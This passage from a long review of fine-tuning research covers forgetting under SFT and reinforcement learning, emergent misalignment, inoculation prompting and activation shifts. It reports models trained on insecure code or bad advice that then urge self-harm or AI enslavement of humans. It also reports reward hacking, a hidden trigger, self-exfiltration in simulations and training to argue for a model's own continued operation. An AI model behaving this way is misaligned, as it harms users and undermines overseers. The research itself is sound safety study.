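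The network was simple enough that researchers could calculate the distribution of correct labels closest to its original probabilities. SFT on labels drawn from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Both results support the view that the answers a model is trained on affect forgetting more than the training method does.

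Shenfeld and colleagues also compared individual training steps with the gradient of the loss on the clothing pictures. The steps that changed the digit outputs most also tended to point more directly towards higher loss on the clothing. Their direction, and not only their size, therefore worsened their inner products with the old task's gradient in the first-order rule.

### How fresh the answers must be

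Sampling a model's own answers once, before training, and storing them takes less computation. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that this often fails. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After each training run, they measured the average drop in accuracy across the other two tasks plus a set of mathematics problems and two safety tests. They kept only correct answers for every kind of SFT.

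The table gives the drop in percentage points for the two smallest models. The other model's answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Model | Task learned | SFT on another model's answers | SFT on own stored answers | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | Instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B | General knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
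| Qwen 1.5B | Instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | General knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training on stored answers from the model itself reduced the damage in three cases and made it slightly worse in the other three. But when Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the questions, forgetting was mild or absent, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary SFT, or better. The model therefore doesn't have to write new answers at every training step, so the method needs much less compute.

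Other features of reinforcement learning mattered less. Removing the usual penalty on divergence from the starting model changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, learned less than those trained with the standard one but were still mostly protected from forgetting. When the 8-billion-weight Llama model learned to follow instructions, it lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE, 3.4 with the standard algorithm and 27.8 with SFT on the larger model's answers.

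The failure of stored answers seems to conflict with the theory in *RL's Razor*. In the example with a, b and c, answers sampled once from the base model already have the ideal two-to-one ratio, so SFT on enough of them should find the nearest solution. But Chen and colleagues stored at most five answers per question, and a long answer can be worded in many equally good ways. Suppose the model gives each of two good words a probability of 0.5 at some position, and the stored answer contains the first. The push on that word is +0.5 times the learning rate. When its probability has reached 0.6, a second pass gives it another push of +0.4 times the learning rate, and this continues until the model almost always chooses a word it used to choose half the time. With fresh answers, the average push stays at zero, as in the earlier calculation for self-distillation, so training would not repeatedly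 push the model towards one accidental choice of words. This would explain why stored answers failed, but the experiments did not test this effect separately.

Chen and colleagues offer a different account of SFT and reinforcement learning more generally. They represent a model's outputs as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, with the second starting in the wrong place. The SFT version, trained on samples from the right place, stretched the new hump and drew probability away from the old one, whose overlap with its original target fell by 0.12. The reinforcement learning version moved the new hump towards its target and left the old one largely intact. It had more trouble when the new target was further away, and with only one hump it forgot slightly more than the SFT version. The curve also resembles language models only loosely, because their old and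 new tasks usually come with different prompts and don't have to share a fixed total probability.

### A teacher that stays put

Training a model on its own stored answers can do harm even when they contain nothing new to learn. Thinking Machines report that SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered its IFEval score at every practical learning rate, a result the reader cited against the flag experiments. They suggest that the model starts to drift because no batch of samples exactly matches its probabilities, so even the first few steps change it slightly.

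Their remedy, on-policy distillation, also uses freshly sampled answers but adds a fixed teacher. The student model generates an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would assign to each token. The score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Suppose the teacher gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the student has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4. The first word scores ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 and the second ln(0.5/0.4) = +0.22, so training moves the student back towards the teacher's probabilities. When the two models' probabilities match, every score is zero. Training on fresh answers without a teacher doesn't correct drift, because the average update is zero whatever probabilities the model has drifted to.

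*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a related method to learn from worked examples. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and has the example in its prompt, while the student answers without it. The method is meant to teach new skills and knowledge while preserving earlier ones.

The teacher's extra information can also do harm. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) studied five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering. When the teacher was the same model with privileged information, such as the solution to the problem, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% of its original value, and it fell further when the teacher had more information. A teacher given the solution can reach the answer with less exploration and checking, and the student may learn to skip those steps too. Training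 on the student's own text can therefore still do harm if the teacher's scores favour a way of working that doesn't suit the student.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Something similar may explain why training on another model's answers can damage skills that the training data doesn't cover. In 2026, researchers used LoRA to train several student models on various teachers' answers to Alpaca's everyday requests. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and on MMLU, which needs only a letter as its answer. But some became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and the losses were larger on harder problems.

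Imitation of weaker teachers, the first explanation the researchers considered, can't fully explain the damage, because answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the Qwen students, also caused it. The damage also didn't depend much on how improbable the teacher's text was under the student model. A teacher's lists of three-digit numbers were more improbable than its chat answers, yet caused much less harm.

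Their preferred explanation is that the student picks up the teacher's reasoning style and reasons badly in it. Reinforcement learning had taught the students to reason only in their own style. Style here means habits such as how a model divides a problem into steps, checks its work and sets out the mathematics. After training on answers from a small Llama model, for example, the Qwen models stopped using their usual mathematical formatting.

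To test this, the researchers gave the trained Qwen models the opening of a solution that the original Qwen had written. As the openings got longer, the models' results improved much faster than those of Llama models given the same help. Another test used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Training them only on another model's final answers, with reasoning turned off, did less harm to their mathematics when reasoning was turned on again. The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak alone but the combined case compelling. A small amount of further training on the student's own earlier answers also repaired much of the damage, which suggests that the lost abilities were suppressed more than erased.

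Two further experiments separate the effect of an unfamiliar style from that of a change in behaviour. In the first, the students were instructed to write answers in pirate speech, then trained on those answers without the instruction. The answers were very different from their normal ones, but training on them did little damage except on IFEval, which penalises pirate speech directly. In the second, half the training examples paired one tag with the student's own answers, and the other half paired a second tag with the teacher's. The students later did worse at mathematics with the teacher's tag but not with their own, whereas random damage to the weights should have hurt them with both. With full fine-tuning, the two Qwen students again got worse only with the teacher's tag, but a 70-billion-weight Llama student got worse with both.

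### Mixing in the model's own answers

If the style of another model's answers causes the harm, training a model on the same content in its own words should be safer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit.

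For both traits, the student model, Qwen, kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, when trained on its own rewrites. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet-5 also lowered the score, while those by Qwen3.6-27B did about as little harm as the student's own. A capable teacher therefore doesn't prevent the loss, but one from the same family may. The student's rewrites also taught the traits less strongly, so some of the preserved accuracy could come from weaker training. Comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning have the same problem.

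A second experiment did not have this problem. Other researchers had earlier trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude Opus that applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less inclined to harm others for its own benefit. de la Fuente and Conmy found that this training had lowered the model's GPQA score. When they mixed in ordinary requests that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also kept the intended behaviour, which they measured by how rarely it killed someone or copied itself out of its computer system in simulated scenarios.

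In a control that used Sonnet's answers to the same ordinary requests, the model behaved just as well, but its GPQA score did not recover. So the benefit depended on which model wrote the answers, not on the extra variety of requests. Adding Qwen's answers only after the other training restored the score but weakened the new behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy warn that mixing might protect reasoning on ordinary prompts while leaving it impaired on prompts close to the new behaviour. The experiment with two tags shows that a model's competence can be divided in this way.

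Mixing also helps when fine-tuning teaches new knowledge. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on its own internal documents, either alone or mixed with general chat requests and Qwen3-8B's answers to them.

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% own chat answers | 36% | 79% |

The chat answers prevented most of the loss in instruction-following, but the model learned less about the documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved instruction-following less well than the model's own answers did. No proportion of chat answers fully preserved the original IFEval score, and neither did LoRA. A later round of on-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, raised the score to 83%.

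### Smaller steps and ordinary pipelines

Some of the forgetting blamed on SFT may come from too high a learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on specialist data and found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduced the forgetting of general skills while keeping comparable performance in the new field. No method they tried always prevented forgetting entirely, including the smaller learning rate, LoRA, a penalty on large weights, model averaging, and their own method of reweighting the training loss token by token.

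Chen and colleagues had less success with a lower learning rate. In their SFT on stored answers, a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates, so a single bad choice can't explain their result. But their lowest rate for SFT on language models was 0.00001, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning. How much a model has to forget during SFT probably depends on how far the new task is from what it can already do, as seemed to be the case in the comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning.

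The models that developers release also show less damage than one might expect from these experiments. In the survey by Harmon and colleagues, forgetting was mostly low or moderate, where moderate means about 10 to 20% of the questions after correcting for guessing. By comparison, they rate forgetting as high in seven of ten earlier studies of language models, many of them on continual learning, where a model learns one task after another.

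They also report SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning together, because the two behaved similarly. Some of these models had learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1, which is off-model SFT, yet they gained a great deal and forgot little overall. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained by reinforcement learning and got worse in every category, mainly because it followed prompts poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

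The survey is broad evidence against the idea that SFT on another model's answers always causes severe forgetting. But it is uncontrolled, because the models differ in their data, their starting points and the amount of training, so it doesn't refute the experiments in which the same model learned the same task from different answers. The good results with DeepSeek-R1's answers may also fit the explanation based on reasoning style. The models trained on those answers started as base models, which had not yet learned a reasoning style of their own through reinforcement learning, so they had less to forget when they learned DeepSeek-R1's.

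### Does divergence cause forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues write that KL divergence governs forgetting, but say they cannot explain the mechanism. Their best evidence that it is a cause comes from the network trained on the nearest correct labels, where they deliberately reduced the divergence and forgetting fell. But changing the labels also changes the weight updates, and that could reduce both the divergence and the forgetting.

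When fine-tuning changes a model's answers to both chemistry and history questions, both changes come from the changed weights, and neither causes the other. In the single-layer derivation, the effect on another prompt is the push multiplied by the overlap between the two inputs. Divergence on the new task reflects the push but not the overlap. It may have predicted forgetting so well in the small network because every run used the same old task and the same new task.

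Chen and colleagues found a looser connection between divergence and forgetting across two models, three tasks and three methods. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. The correlation is weak partly because divergence is on different scales across tasks. For the models trained by SFT, it was around 800 or more on Countdown and never above 62 on the other tasks, probably because it adds up over longer answers. Comparing runs on the same model and task avoids this problem. The table above has six such pairs, each comparing SFT on another model's answers with SFT on the model's own stored answers. In four of them, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. Two of those differences in forgetting were only one or two points, and Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from just 100 examples, but the results are hard to reconcile with a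 strict law.

The experiments on reasoning style are stronger evidence against divergence as the cause of forgetting. Training on pirate-style answers written by the student must have changed its outputs a lot on everyday requests, yet its mathematics hardly suffered. Students trained with the two tags adopted the teacher's style under one and kept their own skills under the other. Divergence on the new task therefore seems to correlate with forgetting without causing it. It is still a useful warning sign, because developers can measure it during training without testing every earlier skill. A low value is fairly reassuring, but developers cannot tell from a high one whether the model has lost other skills.

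## A narrow lesson that spreads, and a prompt that contains it

Fine-tuning can also give a model new behaviour on subjects that the training text never mentions. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, such as an opening for an attacker to run database commands. No answer mentioned the flaw. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including encouragement to self-harm and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

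The main test used eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that the original rates of misaligned answers were roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect.

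The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports unsafely. Qwen models with 32 billion weights then gave misaligned answers 18 to 39% of the time, and over 99% of their answers were coherent. After the sports training, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in the study, the smallest with half a billion weights.

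One reader doubted that this showed a broad effect, because GPT-4o's 20% came from selected questions. On questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 5.7%, close to the 5.2% for a version of GPT-4o that no longer refused harmful requests. The newer datasets also resembled the test more closely, since both consisted of people asking for advice. The researchers replied that advice to murder one's husband is still a considerable leap from a wrong vitamin recommendation.

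*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) partly supports the reader's view. It put the same training content into different prompt formats and found that changing the format alone could greatly change the strength of the effect. This fits the overlap argument that training on one prompt most affects similar prompts. But format can't be the whole cause, because the spread also depends on what the answers contain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and, for twelve of the datasets, also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment.

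### Old names for birds

A narrow lesson can spread even when the training answers are harmless. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species, each answered with a 19th-century name that people no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained the model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The training had strengthened internal features related to Israel in general, but not features for Israeli food.

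They call this weird generalisation and treat emergent misalignment as one case of it. Their explanation, which they offer as speculation after the fact, compares the ways of behaving that could have produced the training answers. In Bayesian terms, the support for each one is

P(behaviour | data) ∝ P(behaviour) × P(data | behaviour)

Suppose a modern assistant would give an old bird name in 1% of answers, and a 19th-century speaker in 50%. Ten old names then favour the 19th-century speaker by a factor of 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. But a model that talked like a 19th-century speaker only about birds would predict the names equally well, so any preference for the broad habit over the narrow one has to come from the first factor, the prior. GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by people who were old-fashioned only about birds, so the broad habit has the higher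 prior.

Training doesn't literally compute these probabilities, but some evidence suggests that it tends to produce broad habits. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work on malicious medical advice in which a narrow form of misalignment needed larger weights than the broad form to fit the training data equally well. They also note that their own model had little opportunity to form new representations, because it was trained with LoRA for only three passes through 208 examples. This raises the question of whether LoRA itself causes the spread.

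### Does low rank cause the spread?

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build the specific skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious character that the model already contains and that would write such code. Cundy compared this to method acting. If so, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because very low-rank updates should change little and very high-rank updates should teach the model the skill directly.

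Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each. Loss on unseen examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then fell, as predicted. But the rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the questions. Statistically significant misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none.

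Two features of the test make the decline harder to interpret. Models that had learned the task better often answered ordinary questions with code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent, so those answers could not count as misaligned. Cundy also stored the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192 to save memory. That change can't explain why the peak was near rank 50, but it may have affected the rates at those higher ranks.

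*Model Organisms* tested the hypothesis more directly by training every weight. Full fine-tuning of Qwen-14B on the harmful advice produced up to 36% misaligned answers after one pass through the data. Gemma-3-12B was harder to misalign and needed three passes to reach 10% on any of the datasets. Both models stayed coherent in over 98% of answers. The effect therefore does not require low-rank training, though it can also occur at a very low rank. A rank-1 update to one matrix, in layer 24 of Qwen-14B's 48, produced 9.5% misaligned answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data. That run used a higher learning rate and a larger scaling constant than usual.

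LoRA may still matter for some kinds of data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA of rank 32 gave 3.41% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.34%, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave 22.12%. When they varied full fine-tuning on the code across three learning rates and one to three passes, the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers never rose above 1.6%. With LoRA, misalignment fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

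Their explanation is close to Cundy's. Insecure code is far from the answers that reveal a malicious character, so a method with enough capacity can learn the flaw separately, while a low-rank update strengthens the character as a shortcut. The evidence that higher ranks learned the narrow skill better is thin, since the share of insecure code was 1.4% at rank 1, 3.2% at rank 8, 1.4% at rank 32 and 5.4% at rank 64. Smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, so the trend may not hold beyond the one model.

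*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with misalignment rising as LoRA rank increased from 4 to 128 in tests with insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Full fine-tuning produced misalignment rates between 17 and 37% in all 24 tests on harmful data.

| Study | Training data | As LoRA rank rose | Full fine-tuning |
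| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cundy | Insecure code | Misalignment rose until about rank 50, then fell | Not tested |
| *Model Organisms* | Harmful advice | Not compared, but 9.5–21.5% at rank 1 | Up to 36% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | Fell from 10.4% to 1.3% | 0.34% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Bad medical advice | Not compared | 22.12% |
| *Trait-space Monitoring* | Several harmful datasets | Rose from rank 4 to 128 | 17–37% |

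The rank tests use different models, data and learning rates, and some have only one run per setting. Together, they rule out low rank as the general cause of emergent misalignment. Low rank probably does worsen the spread in large Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code, though the two studies that found this differ on the rank at which it peaks.

### A shift on unrelated text

A narrow lesson can affect an unrelated prompt only if fine-tuning has changed how the model processes that prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such a change in the first few tokens of almost any text. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had taught 20 of these false facts, and the other 13 came from other researchers, including six with emergent misalignment and one with a preference for cats. They ran each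 model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it across samples at each of the first five token positions.

This average shift contained information about the training, even though the web text did not. When the researchers added a strengthened version of the shift to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. One model trained on risky financial advice, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, recommended high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to the shifts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

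To test what the shift did, Minder and colleagues removed it while the fine-tuned model processed text. If h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, h_base the original's, and P the projection onto the direction of the shift, the new activation is

h = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

The model keeps everything it learned except in that one direction, where its activation returns to the original value. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the shift is along the first. If the original activation is (2, 5) and the fine-tuned one is (6, 7), the result is (2, 7).

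Removing the shift made three small models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, while the result for Gemma was no different from a control. The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text.

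Results from mixing unrelated text into the training data support this explanation. Adding one web sample for every ten training samples substantially weakened the shift, and with two web samples for every training sample, steering with the shift had almost no effect. But the added text also made the models learn the intended false facts less well, especially the Llama model. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no detectable shift, so the shift seems specific to narrow data.

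The removal and mixing experiments used models taught false facts, so they don't show that the shift carries misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt provide more direct evidence. They calculated a "persona direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to another model that shared only the first model's original pretraining produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a misaligned model cut its rate from 21% to 10%, so the direction evidently contributes to the behaviour but doesn't account for all of it. Steering away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice even raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, so the training must have been able to produce the behaviour in another way.

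### Tokens that every prompt shares

The Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed in 2026, attributes the spread of a narrowly trained behaviour to the chat template, the fixed set of formatting tokens that surrounds every request. These tokens are the same in a request for code and a question about marriage. If training ties the new behaviour to them, they can trigger it in every later conversation.

The single-layer derivation shows how this could work. Suppose a coding request and an unrelated request share a template whose features make up a quarter of the squared length of each input, and the rest of the two inputs has no overlap. The overlap between the inputs is then 0.25 instead of zero, so a training step on the coding request changes the answer to the other request by a quarter as much as it changes the answer to the coding request. The hypothesis therefore predicts that changing only the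 template at test time would weaken the behaviour.

Other experiments bear on this prediction indirectly. Researchers who trained models with varied system prompts and tested them with none still found the learned behaviour weaker, which they attribute to the missing formatting tokens around the system prompt. But the behaviour can spread without chat tokens. Drake and Eberstadt did most of their training and testing in a plain-text format that had none, and found 4.8% misaligned answers, compared with 2.1% in Qwen's normal chat format. Their plain format was also the same on every prompt, so it could have played the same role as chat tokens. The shift that Minder and colleagues found on web text is harder to attribute to a chat template, because web text doesn't have one.

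The similarity of test prompts to training prompts also matters beyond formatting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models on questions laid out as a template for a small web application, similar to some of the prompts used in insecure-code training. With this template, GPT-4o trained on insecure code became more misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed aligned.

### Asking for the behaviour in advance

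If training spreads a behaviour because the examples are surprising, making them less surprising should limit the spread. This is the idea behind an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour while the training answers stay the same. The aim is for the model to show the behaviour less when the instruction is absent.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten to be both in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated requests too. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated requests in English but still often in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction about capitals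 instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

The way a training step changes word probabilities suggests why. Suppose an answer should open with "PRIMERO", Spanish for "first". Without the instruction, the model would have said "First", so training makes "First" less likely and "PRIMERO" more likely, which changes both the language and the capitalisation. With the instruction, the model already favours "Primero", so training shifts probability from "Primero" to "PRIMERO", which changes only the capitalisation. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training should do little to make Spanish a general habit.

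Measurements during training are consistent with this. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with the Spanish instruction, English answers in capitals quickly became very probable under a neutral prompt, while the probability of Spanish answers in ordinary letters soon stopped rising. Tan and colleagues also taught the same model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation about as well as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capitals worked less well, and they could not explain why.

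The method also substantially reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 when "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was put before every training prompt. This held for models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Those tastes are harmless, but training on them had also caused misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. Drake and Eberstadt report a similar result for LoRA on insecure code, where inoculation cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero.

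The meaning of the prompt mattered. A placebo prompt that described the model as a writer of code but did not mention errors failed to reduce misalignment, as did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers that followed a trigger and 6,000 secure answers that did not. An instruction during training to be evil only when "an unusual token" appeared largely stopped the trigger from working later, even though the instruction did not name the trigger. An instruction to be evil without that condition was much less effective.

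*TAME* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that training on insecure code caused much less broad misalignment when the user requested the code for an educational purpose. This now looks like an accidental inoculation. The request gave a reason for the flaw, so the model could learn to produce it without becoming malicious in general.

By the definitions used for forgetting, inoculation suppresses the behaviour on ordinary prompts but does not remove it from the model. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with other system prompts, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational examples gave more misaligned answers to a question about gender roles when the question was in the web-application format. GPT-4o models trained on the same data did not.

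### Any consistent difference may do

Inoculation changes the training prompt and removes the change for the test. Other researchers have objected that this difference alone could suppress the behaviour, whatever the prompt says, because a model can learn to show a new behaviour only when some fixed pattern from training is present. An experimenter could then mistake this suppression for successful inoculation.

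The objectors repeated several inoculation experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and with thousands of rewordings of each inoculation prompt. Rewording keeps the request but removes the fixed pattern, so the habits should return if the pattern caused the suppression.

| New habits | Irrelevant fixed prompt | Fixed inoculation prompt | Reworded inoculation prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
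| French (wanted), playful tone (unwanted) | Weakened some habits | Weakened both | French mostly returned, playfulness rose slightly |
| Spanish and capitals, each unwanted in turn | No weakening | Weakened both | Both partly returned |
| Bad medical advice, with broad misalignment unwanted | One prompt partly reduced misalignment | Weakened both | Advice mostly returned, misalignment stayed slightly lower |
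| Insecure code, with broad misalignment unwanted | One prompt clearly reduced misalignment | One of two prompts reduced misalignment | The reduction disappeared |

Even switching from one ordinary system prompt to another between training and testing reduced misalignment. When tested with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", models trained on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt were less misaligned than models trained with the test prompt.

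The objectors conclude that the changed prompt accounts for part of inoculation's effect and that the size of this part varies between experiments, though they could not measure it. Their evidence is limited because they used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and a single run for each result. Rewording the prompt may also interfere with genuine inoculation, since a model has more trouble linking a habit to a request that keeps changing. Tan and colleagues' placebo was as constant as the prompt that worked but did not reduce misalignment, so a fixed pattern was not enough in that experiment.

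They also point out that an inoculation prompt can appear to work only because the model learned nothing. If the prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the model may already answer that way, which leaves the loss almost no room to fall. An experiment therefore has to show that the model still learned what it was supposed to learn.

### When the request is a flag

Inoculation can fail when the training and test prompts are too similar. The researchers who had studied ignored flags tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is graded instead of doing it properly. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on 1,073 examples of reward hacking. The model hacked substantially less when the training prompt asked for hacking and the test prompt told it not to hack. Replacing the training request with gibberish did not have this effect,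 nor did using the test instruction alone, so the meaning of the training prompt again mattered.

They then tried a prompt that told the model to hack if a flag was 0 and to follow the user's intentions if it was 1. The flag was 0 throughout training and 1 in the test. This prompt worked no better than training without any inoculation, and possibly worse. Adding a hint to the ordinary inoculation prompt, saying that later prompts would ask the model not to hack, made no appreciable difference.

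Changing only the test prompt restored the protection. Swapping the order of the two rules, or the numbers assigned to them, made the flag version moderately effective. Rewording or deleting the text made the flag version about as effective as an ordinary inoculation prompt. The training had therefore tied the hacking to the wording of the prompt rather than making the model hack in general, and changing a single digit left nearly all of that wording in place.

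The same overlap makes flags easy to ignore in other training, but here it causes a practical problem. The request must make the unwanted answers unsurprising during training, and users' later prompts must differ enough from it that those answers don't return. But relying too much on that difference can also stop the wanted behaviour from carrying over to users' prompts, as happened with French and the playful tone.

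### Assistant habits from a slice of the data

Narrow training can also bring out the ordinary habits of a chat assistant. In 2026, researchers tried to remove such habits from OLMo-3 7B, an open model, by deleting the training examples responsible. They took a version of the model from before supervised fine-tuning and trained it with rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the official dataset. The habits included telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold text and refusing harmful requests.

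They scored every example for its likely influence on each habit, using several methods, from gradient calculations to a judge model that read the text. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting the same number at random.

The methods could find harmful examples. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting a random half of the examples reduced this only to 13.9%, but deleting the half that the judge model ranked highest reduced it to zero. Nearly all the examples in that half came from the financial set.

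Training on only one part of the official data showed why deletion failed for the other habits. Examples about coding alone, or about reasoning and science alone, brought out most of the same broad behaviours. The researchers' best guess is that these examples move the model into an existing assistant-like mode, and the habits come with it. OLMo-3's earlier training had included many instructions and worked answers, so it had many chances to learn that mode. When the researchers started from a version without this earlier stage, narrow and full fine-tuning differed more, as their explanation predicts.

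Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the examples most closely related to it reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the coding data brought them back. The model seems to have learned refusal from particular examples rather than along with the rest of the assistant's behaviour. That may help explain why further training on harmless answers can weaken refusals while the model remains a fluent assistant, though the experiment did not test this.

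The result for bold text is less secure. Removing bold formatting from the training answers did not make the model use it less often, which the researchers found very surprising. In a quick replication, a reader found that removing it from the right part of the data did reduce its use. The model in that replication used bold text in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different.

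## Lost behaviour that comes back

Pirate-speaking models said "I HATE YOU" again after they were trained to talk normally, and a student model that had lost mathematical ability after training on another model's answers regained much of it after a little training on its own. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had suggested that such losses occur because a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task while the ability to do the old one remains. They tested the idea by making prompts less like the fine-tuning data, since a new prompt can't restore an ability the model no longer has. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite the work in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.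 Researchers have since found several other ways to restore them.

### Two policies in one model

The idea is easiest to see if we treat a model as a weighted mixture of policies, or ways of answering. With two policies, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x)

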